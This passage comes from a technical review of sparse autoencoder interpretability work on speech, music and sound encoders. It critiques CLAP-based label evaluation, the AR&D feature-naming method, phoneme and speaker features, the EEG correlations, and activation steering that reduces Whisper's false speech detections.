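The gap is large enough to suggest that people find Essentia's tags easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the tags are more accurate. It is easier to be sure about a broad tag such as "electronic" than a specific description, even when the description is closer to what the feature does. Forty people rated ten features each, which makes exactly 400 ratings, so each feature had only one listener and there is no way to tell how often two listeners would have agreed. The participants heard only clips that activated the feature, so they couldn't notice if a label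 also fitted clips that didn't activate it.

### When one learned model grades another

A CLAP score measures whether CLAP associates a label with a sound. If the labelling model and CLAP have learned from similar captions, they may make the same mistakes. For example, if both treat every plucked string instrument as a guitar, a feature for the oud, a Middle Eastern lute, would get the label "guitar" from the labelling model and a high score from CLAP, and the score would wrongly appear to confirm the label.

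The metric used to judge labels can influence which model a study uses to write them. Singh and colleagues compared four versions of Gemini by CLAP score and chose Flash 1.5, the oldest, because it scored highest. They found this surprising and acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations. Flash 1.5 may be better at this task, or the newer models may have written more detailed labels that CLAP couldn't score accurately.

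There is good reason to doubt CLAP's scores. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto et al., 2025) compared the scores of two CLAP models with human ratings of how well 2,405 descriptions matched their sounds. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.28 for both models. Fine-tuning one of them on human ratings raised it to as much as 0.46. The descriptions were captions of everyday sounds, not labels for features, but judging a label is much the same task.

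Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, tested finer distinctions in music. They took captions such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" and swapped one property between the two instruments. The four CLAP-type models they tested scored the original caption higher than the swapped one in 43% to 52% of cases on average, where guessing gives 50%. In all four models, the swap changed the caption's vector less than replacing words with synonyms did. CLAP may well be able to reject "violin" as a label for a drum feature, but it can't be trusted to check which instrument carries the melody or which one is distorted.

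CLAP scores can change from one run to the next. CLAP models accept audio of a fixed length, so they repeat or pad short clips and cut long ones. *BRACE* (2025) points out that this introduces randomness.

Using an audio language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Cheng and Lerch gave the same captions to Qwen2-Audio, which chose correctly 68% of the time. Without hearing the music, it still chose correctly 64% of the time, because some combinations of instruments and properties are more common than others. On another set of recordings, built so that neither caption was more plausible, it chose correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. A language model that writes or checks labels may likewise favour a plausible label over one that matches the clip.

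### AR&D: choosing clips, scoring features and naming them

*AR&D*, short for "audio retrieve and describe", covers the whole process for Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. Once Faisal and colleagues have trained their SAEs, they look for each feature's most and least representative clips. They score every clip by

$$r = \mu \times c$$

where μ is the feature's average value over the clip's tokens and c, the coverage, is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose that two clips have 100 tokens each. In the first, the feature has a value of 10 on five tokens, and in the second it has a value of 0.5 on all 100. Both have an average of 0.5, but the first clip scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the second 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

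The score is meant to avoid clips in which a feature activates only for an instant, because such a short sound may mean little. But it also penalizes clips when the sound a feature responds to is naturally short. Since μ and c are both divided by the number of tokens, the same door slam scores 100 times lower in a clip that is ten times as long. The top clips for a door-slam feature may therefore just be the shortest ones.

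The team keeps the four highest-scoring clips, H, and the four lowest-scoring ones, L. It then uses CLAP to measure how alike the clips in each set sound, and calculates the monosemanticity score by which it also compared expansion factors:

$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sqrt{(\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_L^2)/2}}$$

E is the average cosine similarity between pairs of clips in a set, and σ is how much these similarities vary. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

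Four clips make only six pairs, so the estimates of σ are rough, and m depends heavily on them. If the average similarity is 0.8 among the top clips and 0.2 among the bottom ones, m is 5.4 when σ is 0.05 and 0.15, respectively, but 9.2 when σ is 0.02 and 0.09. The score also doesn't measure weaker activations. A feature whose top four clips are all dog barks gets a high score even if its next hundred are sirens. The bottom clips are a poor check too, because a sparse feature is likely to be inactive on a large part of the roughly 118,000 clips. Those clips all tie at zero, so L could contain any four of them.

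The team keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring features. The audio language model SeaLLM-Audio-7B writes a detailed caption for each of a feature's four top clips, and the text model Llama-3-70B-Instruct describes what the captions have in common.

To evaluate the names, Faisal and colleagues compared them with the reference labels of the FSD50K test set, which has 10,231 clips of everyday sounds. They matched each name to at most one reference label and accepted a match if the CLAP similarity was above 0.7. These are the results for layer 26:

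| Method | Best monosemanticity score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations, no SAE | 1.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SAE, random clips | 2.13 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| SAE, clips ranked by average value | 4.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SAE, clips ranked by coverage | 5.28 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| SAE, clips ranked by both (AR&D) | 9.33 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The last three rows use the same SAE and the same captioning models, so the rise in F1 from 0.42 to 0.60 comes from how the team chose its clips. This is useful for anyone who labels features, because changing the ranking rule takes almost no extra work. AR&D had a lower F1 in earlier layers, at 0.49 in layer 5 and 0.55 in layer 16.

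This evaluation uses CLAP both to help select which features to keep and to determine whether a feature's name matches a reference label. The two results aren't independent, because a feature whose clips CLAP groups together may well get a name that CLAP can match.

An expert study of 50 randomly selected concepts relies less on CLAP. The experts listened to the most representative clips, wrote their own descriptions, and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. AR&D's names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names based on the original activations. AR&D's names were also closer to the experts' descriptions. Their CLAP similarity was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the baseline, and their BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, was 0.92, compared with 0.23.

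This is good evidence that the names describe the clips. But the experts heard the same kind of clips that the captioner had used, so the study couldn't show whether a feature also responds to other sounds, or fails to respond to many sounds that fit its name.

The team's last test changes the features while the model runs. It sets a feature related to emotion or gender to a chosen value, feeds the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, and has Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge whether the model's answer moves to the target category:

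| Intended change | Original activations | AR&D |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 13% | 75% |
| Sad to happy | 8% | 68% |
| Happy to angry | 4% | 47% |
| Female to male | 9% | 61% |

Faisal and colleagues attribute the weaker result for anger to a shortage of angry samples. These results support the emotion and gender labels, because changing the features has roughly the effect you would expect from their labels. The comparison would be stronger with a third column for randomly chosen SAE features, since any large change to the activations might alter some answers. It also doesn't show whether the thousands of other labels are accurate.

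### A checklist for accepting a label

Most of these methods examine only the audio that activates a feature. To see what that misses, suppose that a feature has the label "laughter" and a test set contains 100 clips with laughter and 900 without:

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with laughter | 40 | 60 |
| Clips without laughter | 10 | 890 |

For example, a feature labeled "laughter" might be active on 50 clips, 40 of which contain laughter. Someone who listens only to those 50 clips would accept the label. But if the feature is inactive on another 60 clips that contain laughter, it misses 60% of the laughter clips. If those 60 clips contain mostly low-pitched laughs, the feature needs a narrower label.

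Before accepting a label, researchers can take these steps:

1. Listen to weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones, and play each clip with some of the surrounding audio.
2. Test the label on examples that played no part in writing it. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, the team wrote labels from each feature's five strongest examples and tested them on weaker ones, with an AUC of 0.92 for text features but only 0.65 for audio features and 0.56 for mixed ones.
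3. Find clips that fit the label but leave the feature silent. For the "ba" feature, almost any recording of a man who doesn't say "ba" would disprove "a man is speaking".
4. Include near misses among the silent clips. A label of "ba" needs tests with "pa", "da" and "bee", and a label of "baroque harpsichord" needs baroque violin music and modern harpsichord music.
5. Report precision and recall separately, and compare them with the scores of a feature that is always active.
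6. Use a judge that didn't write the label. The CosyVoice3 team used the same Gemini model for both jobs and warns that this could inflate its scores.
7. Have at least two people listen to a sample of the features, and mix in labels from other features to see whether they notice.
8. Leave the feature unnamed if no label passes, and report how many features that applies to.

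## What the features show about speech and sound encoders

A speech encoder turns sound into vectors from which other networks can recover words, so one would expect its early layers to represent mainly acoustic properties and its later layers more linguistic ones. The features that researchers have found in HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper mostly fit that expectation, but several of the reported numbers depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

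### Pitch and formants

In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues sorted their 88 acoustic descriptors into seven families, including pitch, loudness, formants and rhythm. For each SAE, they took the ten descriptors they could predict best from its features and counted how many came from each family. The earlier result that pitch was predicted well in the early layers of WavLM and HuBERT, and formants in layer 12, comes from these counts. The sparsity of the SAE hardly affected the counts, and layer depth affected them less in AST and MERT.

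A top-ten list only ranks descriptors against each other. If R² for pitch fell from 0.8 in layer 3 to 0.4 in layer 12 while R² for formants stayed at 0.6, formants would move up the list without becoming any easier to predict. The counts therefore show that the balance shifts from pitch to formants, but not that the later layer holds more information about formants.

Research without SAEs has found similar results. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that HuBERT and WavLM encode the identity of phones (individual speech sounds) and words towards their higher layers. The paper links this to their training, in which they predict units learned from an intermediate layer of an earlier model. The first version of HuBERT instead predicted units derived from the spectrum, and its phonetic content peaked at a lower layer.

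The layer pattern is thus something that ordinary probes can find, and the SAEs only reduced the number of dimensions that each prediction needed.

Some acoustic properties may not suit SAE features, because each feature stands for a single direction in the activations. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) trained probes on CLAP and eight other audio models. Reverberation, loudness and relative pitch were encoded roughly linearly, although some models discard loudness by design. Spectral centroid, the measure of brightness, needed a nonlinear probe. An SAE might represent brightness with several features that each cover part of its range, but no single feature's value would rise steadily with brightness.

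Martel and colleagues also found that the direction for relative pitch differed a lot between types of audio, while the directions for reverberation and loudness stayed similar. Mariotte and colleagues used only singing, so their pitch features would need to be tested separately on speech.

### Laughter, whispering and other events

Aparin and colleagues searched the SAEs of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small for single features that could pick out labelled recordings with an F1 above 0.5. They report these layers:

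| Label | HuBERT-base | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1 to 5 | None reported |
| Laughter | 1 to 6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezes | Within 1 to 7 | Within 1 to 7 |
| Breathing | No reliable feature | No reliable feature |
| Animal sounds | No reliable feature | No reliable feature |

The paper reports only one score, an F1 of 0.6 for whispering in layer 4 of HuBERT. This score would probably be lower on new recordings.

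Almost all of these detectors are in the first seven of twelve layers, which seems to conflict with *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026). That study trained probes to recognise speaking styles from the audio encoders of language models that accept sound. The probes' accuracy rose from about 47–55% at the start of the encoder to about 82–85% in its late layers. The models differ, but the tests also measure different things. A probe can combine weak evidence from every dimension, whereas Aparin and colleagues accepted a label only if one feature could detect it alone. Information about whispering could become easier for a probe to read in later layers even as it spreads over more features.

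Aparin and colleagues suggest that their SAEs had no reliable feature for breathing or animal sounds because the models encode these concepts in a distributed way. For animal sounds, the label itself could be the problem. Suppose that a fifth of the animal recordings are dogs and that one feature detects dogs perfectly. Its precision for "animal sounds" is 1, but its recall is only 0.2, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} = 0.33$$

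and the search rejects it. The team's own captioning method did produce the label "birds chirping", so at least one feature probably responds to one kind of animal.

Sadov's inspection of a Whisper model also suggests that features group sounds differently from the labels. One feature responded to bird and insect calls, another to bleating, human laughter and bird calls, and a third to sirens and the cries of animals and infants. The sounds within a group can be similar, as a siren and a crying baby are both loud, high and drawn out, but none of the groups matches the category "animal". Breathing detection could instead have failed because many recordings contain audible breaths that nobody labeled, so correct detections there would count as mistakes. Labeling each animal separately and marking breaths by hand would test both explanations.

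A speech recogniser can also represent sounds such as coughs and sirens. Sadov looked for features for these sounds because Gong and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a linear layer could recognise background sounds even from the deepest encoder layers of Whisper large-v1. Training on transcripts evidently doesn't remove this information.

### Where speech starts and stops

Aparin and colleagues found the features for the start and end of speech in layer 11 of HuBERT by looking only at the five features whose activation frequency differed most between speech and other audio. They saw similar features in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper, some near the input and some near the output, but they show only the pair from layer 11.

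Sadov found comparable features in two other Whisper models. In large-v3, feature 87 responded to the start of speech after silence, and feature 36618 to the silence before speech. In Whisper Tiny, feature 17 responded to boundaries between words even where the speaker didn't pause. Whisper models may represent the boundaries of speech and the boundaries between words separately, but the evidence is a few examples that one person inspected.

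The sound in a frame may not explain the features active on it. For example, the feature for silence before speech is active on frames that sound the same as any other silence. The encoder can distinguish them only because attention gives each frame information about later audio. Someone who played back just the active frames would hear nothing and might discard the feature.

### How well the features identify phonemes

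Aparin and colleagues' phoneme accuracies, 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT, come from layer 12 of each model. Their criterion, that any one active feature with the right label is enough, is lenient because many features are active at once. During a "b", features with the labels "b", "d" and "p" might all be active. The frame counts as correct, although someone who saw only these labels couldn't tell which consonant the speaker had said. If n labelled features are active and each has the right label with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

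$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

English has about 40 phonemes, so a random label is right about 2.5% of the time. Random labels would score 40% with 20 labelled features active and 72% with 50, because only one of the labels has to be right.

The team's labels are better than random, because each one matched more than half of its feature's active frames. But an accuracy of 0.92 is also compatible with mediocre labels. If four features are active and each label is right only half the time, the formula gives 94%. The formula's figures are only a guide, because errors across real features aren't independent.

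A shuffled baseline would make the 0.92 accuracy more informative. Researchers would randomly shuffle the phoneme labels, leave each feature's activity unchanged, and repeat the test with the same criterion. A shuffled score of 0.85 would suggest that little of the original accuracy reflects real structure, while a score of 0.4 would suggest that most of it does. Reporting each phoneme separately would also help, since a few common ones can dominate the average.

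A stricter test would allow only one answer per frame. For example, researchers could add up the values of the active features for each phoneme label and choose the label with the highest total. They could then compare the result with a linear probe on the original activations and with always guessing the most common phoneme. Running the same labelling procedure on the 768 original coordinates would show whether the SAE had made phonemes any easier to find.

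Without such baselines, the three-point difference between the models is weak evidence of which one represents phonemes better. It could arise because more of Whisper's active features have labels. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* suggests that Whisper's training favours knowledge of words over knowledge of phones, since the model has to predict pieces of written words.

Labeling features frame by frame can also miss a good feature. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), which doesn't use SAEs, describes how these models encode the phonemes around a frame as well as the current one. A feature that reliably activates when the previous phoneme was b would be active during many different phonemes, so it would get no label.

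Some features may respond to whole words. In Whisper large-v3, Sadov labelled one feature "you" and another "I". But the word "I" sounds the same as the vowel in "time" and "my", so only recordings of such words could show whether that feature responds to the word or the vowel. A feature labelled with a phoneme also doesn't hold everything the model encodes about that phoneme, since erasing one spoken vowel from HuBERT takes more than a thousand features.

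### Classes of consonants in HuBERT's last layer

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, studied a larger, 24-layer HuBERT model that had been fine-tuned for speech recognition. Parra trained an SAE on activations from the MLP in the model's last layer, recorded while the model processed TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with phonetic labels. The training data covered 762,438 frames, or just over four hours of speech. The SAE had 4,096 features, and Parra tuned its L1 penalty until about 3% of them, or roughly 123, were active on each frame.

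Parra then took the features whose values varied most and averaged each one's activation over broad classes of sounds, such as vowels, stops ("p", "t", "k") and affricates ("ch" and the "j" in "judge"):

| Features | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 385, 2026, 3233, 3623 | Higher averages for affricates |
| 170, 1627, 3320 | Active across all classes |

Several other features had higher averages for stops than for vowels. Parra concludes that the features are only partly monosemantic. The SAE separated some sound classes, but many of the most variable features still responded to several classes.

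As further evidence, Parra plotted when the ten most variable features exceeded a threshold and saw short, separate bursts, which the paper compares to the spikes of nerve cells. However, each feature's threshold was the 99th percentile of its own values, so by definition every feature exceeded it on 1% of the frames, and the plot would look sparse for any signal. The bursts are also weak evidence, because neighbouring frames of speech are similar and most signals that follow speech stay high for several frames in a row.

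Parra also grouped the sparse codes into clusters. Four clusters matched classes such as silence, vowels and stops more closely than the rest, whose associations were spread more evenly across classes. Parra doesn't report how many of the 4,096 features respond mainly to one class, and chose among three SAEs partly by how good their features looked. The results therefore show that features for affricates can form in this layer, but not how typical they are. Sadov's small SAE on Whisper Tiny had a similar feature for "ch" and "sh", so features for groups of related consonants may not be unique to HuBERT.

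### Speech sounds and speakers in the same dictionary

Ideally, a feature labelled "ch" would carry no information about who is speaking. In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of separation on the speech encoders WavLM Large and SPEAR XLarge. Their SAEs had 5,120 features, with 256 active on each frame, and took the average of each encoder's layers as input.

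An ordinary SAE kept information about both speech sounds and speakers. One probe recognised phones in LibriSpeech from WavLM's sparse codes with an error rate of 6.84%, and another used the codes to pick the right speaker out of 251 every time. Sparsity alone didn't separate the features into one set for speech sounds and another for voices.

The team therefore assigned every feature to one of two groups during training. A phone recogniser had to work from the linguistic group, and classifiers for speaker and prosody (pitch and loudness over time) from the other. In the full method, adversaries also tried to recover the unwanted information from each group, and the SAE learned to make them fail. For SPEAR, new probes trained afterwards gave these results with one version of the method:

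| | Linguistic group: phone errors | Linguistic group: speaker accuracy | Voice group: phone errors | Voice group: speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversaries | 4.75% | 99.8% | 12.36% | 100% |
| With adversaries | 8.94% | 0.6% | 80.26% | 99.6% |

Without adversaries, either group of features was enough to identify both the phones and the speaker. Information about both was spread so widely across the dictionary that each group kept nearly all of it. With adversaries, the groups separated well, but phone errors in the linguistic group almost doubled.

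The separation was less complete for WavLM. With the same version of the method, a probe still identified the speaker from the linguistic group 14.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. On podcasts with 700 speakers, the probe's accuracy was 29.2%, compared with 0.14% for guessing.

Some of this mixing is unsurprising, because the speaker probe used averages over an utterance. Even features for individual phones could identify someone who pronounces "s" unusually strongly, or whose microphone cuts off high frequencies. The results show that an ordinary SAE doesn't keep a speaker's identity out of the features that carry speech sounds, though they don't rule out clean phoneme features.

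### Speech, music and other sounds by layer

Aparin and colleagues also asked how many features specialise in speech, music or other sounds. For each feature, they measured the share of frames in each type of audio on which it was active. They assigned it to a type if this share exceeded its share in the other types by a margin τ:

$$f_{\mathrm{type}} - f_{\mathrm{other}} \geq \tau$$

They repeated this for whole recordings, counting a feature as active if it was active at least once. The smallest accepted margin was 0.04 for frames and 0.3 for recordings.

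In Whisper-small, music features made up roughly 20% to 28% of all features at the recording level, with a peak around layer 5. Speech features peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and dropped to a few percent by layer 7. At the frame level, however, speech features rose from about 2% in layer 6 to 3.5% in layer 7. Aparin and colleagues take this difference as a sign that some layers encode speech more locally. HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper at the recording level and fewer at the frame level.

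The margins strongly affect these counts. On average, a feature in these SAEs is active on 0.8% of frames, so most features can't reach a difference of four percentage points, however specialised they are. A perfect detector for a phoneme that fills 3% of speech frames would not count as a speech feature, whereas a feature active on 50% of speech frames and 40% of music frames would, although it responds to both. Using the ratio between the two frequencies would reduce this bias against rare features, as long as they were active often enough to measure.

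When features are compared by the share of recordings in which they are active, differences in recording length can make a feature look specialised when it isn't. By the same calculation as for dead features, a feature that is active on a random 0.1% of frames in every type of audio would have a 14% chance of being active at least once in a three-second sound effect (150 frames) and a 78% chance in 30 seconds of music (1,500 frames). This difference of 64 points exceeds even the strictest margin of 0.5, so the feature would count as a music feature. The effect would be smaller if the feature were active in runs of consecutive frames, but a fair comparison still requires recordings of equal length. This bias would add to any effect of the music-heavy training data.

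Features for other sounds were almost absent in HuBERT and rare in Whisper, but this too depends partly on how features were counted. The team compared speech, music and sound effects in pairs as well as all three together. A feature that responds equally to music and sound effects, but not to speech, distinguishes each of them from speech in the paired comparisons, so it counts as both a music feature and a sound feature. In most layers, nearly all sound features were also music features. The layer-by-layer figures leave out features that belong to more than one type, so they miss features that respond to anything except speech.

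### Chords and keys in music encoders

Lin and Xia found more specific structure in the music encoders MuQ and MusicFM than feature counts, which don't show what the features respond to. They made three versions of each recording, each a semitone higher than the last, and trained one SAE per version. All three SAEs had to activate the same-numbered features at the same moment, so if feature 10 of one SAE represented a C major chord, feature 10 of the next should represent C sharp major.

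They then compared decoder directions to find the feature of the original SAE that best matched this higher counterpart, and called it the successor. Following successors from one feature to the next sometimes led back to the start after 12 steps, the number of semitones in an octave. In both encoders, such rings corresponded to the 12 major chords and the 12 minor chords. Once someone has named one or two features in a ring, they can name the others from their order.

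Another ring of features seemed to follow the key. In a piece in B flat major, only one of its features was active, and only when the chord's root was E flat, the fourth note of the scale. In minor keys, the ring tended to follow the major key that uses the same notes.

The method encourages SAEs to line up by pitch, which biases it toward finding pitch structure. Still, nothing forces a chain of successors to close after exactly 12 steps, and some chains end early. The rings were interpreted by looking at examples, and the SAEs were trained on 326 synthesised songs, so the ring of musical keys in particular needs testing on more real recordings.

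### Comparing features with brain activity

Aparin and colleagues also tested whether any features follow the electrical activity of people's brains. They used public electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages on the scalp, from 19 people listening to audiobooks. Each person heard 15 minutes of speech. The team used a single electrode, Pz, at the back of the head on the midline, and fitted a linear model for each feature:

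$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, s(t - \tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here s is the feature's value over time, r is the voltage, and ε is the part of the voltage the model doesn't predict. The weight w(τ) describes how the voltage changes τ seconds after the feature activates. If w(0.1) is positive, the voltage tends to rise 0.1 seconds after the feature activates.

The test went as follows:

1. Pick 1,000 HuBERT features and 1,000 Whisper features at random from those active at least once per second on average. All come from layer 12. (The appendix names Whisper-base, but that model has only six encoder layers, so it must mean Whisper-small.)
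2. Filter the EEG to keep frequencies between 1 and 8 hertz.
3. On six minutes of audio, find the delay at which each feature's weight is highest and the delay at which it is lowest.
4. On the other nine minutes, test whether the weight is above zero at the first delay and below zero at the second.
5. Correct for the number of tests with the Holm-Bonferroni method.

Choosing the delays on separate audio matters because the highest of many noisy weights will usually look positive by chance. The correction also matters because each model has 2,000 tests, two per feature, and about 100 would pass by chance at a significance level of 0.05. If the correction covers all 2,000, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025.

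About 10 of the Whisper features (1%) and 15 of the HuBERT features (1.5%) passed, with delays ranging from 0 to 500 milliseconds. The brain needs time to process sound, but Aparin and colleagues point out that the encoders have access to later audio. A feature may therefore activate at a different point in a sound from the one that triggers the brain's response, which could explain the delays near zero.

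After such a strict correction, at least some of these correlations are probably not due to chance. But the tests don't measure how much of the EEG signal the features explain, and a very small effect can pass if it is consistent across listeners. The features that failed may also be related to the signal, but too weakly to detect with nine minutes of audio.

The main difficulty is that many of the features that passed respond mostly to particular vowels. Vowels are usually the loudest part of a syllable, and slow EEG signals are known to follow changes in the loudness of speech. A vowel feature could therefore correlate with the EEG just because both follow loudness, even if the brain contains nothing like that feature. The choice of electrode doesn't resolve this, because Aparin and colleagues chose Pz based on an earlier study that found it informative about how unexpected a word's meaning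 was, which has little to do with vowels.

Researchers can test whether a simpler property explains the correlation between a feature and brain responses by adding that property as a separate predictor. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, predict brain responses from the SAE features of text models and also include surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. For audio, the obvious predictors to add are loudness and the times at which phonemes begin. If a vowel feature still improved predictions on new audio with these included, loudness alone couldn't explain the correlation.

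The prominence of vowels needs to be compared with a baseline. Aparin and colleagues considered only features active at least once per second, which favours common sounds, so vowel features may be just as frequent among the tested features that failed. They could check what share of all 1,000 tested features respond mainly to vowels. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* makes a similar comparison, between the types of phoneme that go with each electrode's response and how common those types are in the whole dataset.

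## Steering speech recognition and speech synthesis through features

A feature that is active whenever someone laughs might represent laughter, or it might represent the loud, breathy sound that usually accompanies it. Researchers often can't tell which from recordings alone, just as they couldn't separate vowels from loudness in the EEG test. Steering is a stronger test, in which researchers change the feature while the model runs, keep the input the same, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label. If raising a "laughter" feature makes a text-to-speech model laugh, the later layers must respond to the feature's direction.

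A probe's accuracy at a layer may not predict whether steering will work there. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell slow from fast speech at every layer of three text-to-speech models. The probes were close to perfect at almost every layer. The team then steered the models by pushing the activations towards slow or fast speech at one layer at a time, and measured the speaking rate. Steering had almost no effect in early layers. Its effect was largest about halfway through each model and weakened again towards the output.

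A successful intervention shows that pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction is enough to change the output, for example by adding laughter. It doesn't show that the model normally produces laughter that way, especially if the push is far larger than any value the feature takes without intervention.

### Two ways to steer

Let s be a vector with one entry per feature: 1 for features to raise, −1 for features to lower, and 0 for the rest. A number α sets the strength. Researchers can add αs to the sparse vector and decode the result:

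$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(f(x) + \alpha s) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Or they can add the same features' decoder directions to the original activation, as Singh and colleagues do in MusicGen:

$$x' = x + \alpha W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,s$$

Because the decoder is linear, the first formula equals x̂ + αW_dec s. Both methods therefore add the same vector, the first to the reconstruction and the second to the original activation, so their results differ by the reconstruction error. In the toy example from the first section, the activation (0.1, 1.9) has the reconstruction (0, 1.9). Raising feature 3 by 1 adds its direction, (−0.6, 0.8), which gives (−0.6, 2.7) with the first method and (−0.5, 2.7) with the second.

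If s and α stay the same throughout a recording, SAE steering adds one fixed vector to every frame, as steering without an SAE does. The sum of six decoder directions is also a single dense direction, although *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* contrasts its combination of six sparse features with such a direction. The SAE provides a different way to find the vector, and possibly names for its parts.

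Other rules depend on the feature's current value:

| Rule | Inactive feature (0) becomes | Active feature (2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Set to 3 | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying can't switch on an inactive feature. Subtracting 1 from an inactive feature gives −1, a value that an SAE with non-negative features never produces. When only 50 of 6,144 features are active on a frame, this happens to most of the features that researchers try to lower.

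### Strength and controls

A steering strength of 1 is a small change for a feature that typically has a value of 5, but a large one for a feature that is typically 0.4. Some studies therefore multiply each feature's strength in s by that feature's average value. Even with this scaling, weak steering has no visible effect and very strong steering breaks the model, so researchers need to test several strengths and report the damage along with the intended effect.

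Steering with a random vector of equal length shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause. This comparison matters most when the goal is to stop a behaviour, because a damaged model may stop doing many things. Using the same number of random features doesn't guarantee equal length. Six decoder directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √6, or about 2.4, if they are at right angles, and 6 if they all point the same way. Features chosen for one emotion may well point in more similar directions than random ones, which would make their sum longer.

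Researchers also need a steering vector made without an SAE. The usual one is the difference between two average activations:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar{x}_{\mathrm{other}}$$

If a steering vector computed without the SAE works as well and does no more damage, the SAE wasn't needed for control, although its features may still help to explain what changed. Studies that decode the steered features also need the unsteered reconstruction as a baseline.

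### False speech detections in Whisper-small

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings of noise. Its decoder also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, by way of a special marker in its vocabulary. For *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues counted a clip without speech as a false detection if this probability was below 0.5. They then built a steering vector for Whisper-small:

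1. Run clips without speech through Whisper and the SAE.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict false detections from the feature values.
3. Keep the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative.
4. Lower the features that predict a false detection and raise those that predict a correct rejection, all by the same amount α.
5. Decode the result and pass it to the rest of the model.

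On FSD50K, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.72 with all features, 0.73 with 100 and 0.35 with only the best one. About 26% of these clips are false detections, so a classifier that labelled every clip a false detection would score about 0.41. The single best feature does worse than this baseline, and the signal seems to be spread over dozens of features.

The results below give the share of false detections on three collections of noise and sound effects, and WER on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. The plain vector is the difference between the average activations of clips with and without false detections, scaled to length 1.

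| Setting | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper-small | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 5.2% |
| Plain vector, α = 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5.3% |
| 10 SAE features, α = 3 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5.4% |
| 100 SAE features, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| 100 SAE features, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.4% |

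At a steering strength of 1, the false detection rate fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on MUSAN, from 0.26 to 0.09 on FSD50K and from 0.51 to 0.14 on WHAM. The word error rate rose from 5.2% with the unsteered SAE to 5.5%. At a strength of 3, false detections almost disappeared, but Whisper could no longer transcribe speech.

The paper reports a 70% reduction at strength 1, measured from unmodified Whisper. Compared with the unsteered SAE, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.12, a reduction of about 61%. On WHAM, reconstruction alone accounts for 0.15 of the total drop of 0.37. The paper says this effect needs further study.

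Aparin and colleagues chose the 100 features on FSD50K and describe no separate part of it for testing, so the 0.09 may be too optimistic. The other two collections are a better test, and the features transferred well to them. On WHAM, features chosen on FSD50K left a rate of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the table, while features chosen on WHAM itself left 0.29. But the team compared results on all three collections before choosing FSD50K as the source and setting the steering strength and the number of features.

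It is also hard to tell how much better the SAE is than the plain vector. The plain vector was still improving at strength 3, the highest the team tested, and WER had risen by only 0.2 points, so a stronger version might have matched the SAE. The SAE setting with the most similar damage to WER uses ten features. Its results are almost the same as the plain vector's on MUSAN and FSD50K and better on WHAM, where the SAE alone already helps. The experiment included no random direction for comparison.

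The larger problem is that a lower rate of false detections shows only that Whisper's no-speech probability went up, not that it invented less text. Aparin and colleagues report that steering hardly changed this probability on LibriSpeech, so they rely on WER there. If that also holds at strength 3, Whisper still gave a low no-speech probability while getting almost every word wrong. On noise, it could give a high no-speech probability and still invent a sentence. Counting the words Whisper writes per minute of noise would show whether steering reduces invented text.

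In the main text, the SAE is at the last encoder layer, but in the appendix the intervention comes after the eighth layer, so anyone repeating the experiment should also test more than one layer.

### A follow-up with separate test data

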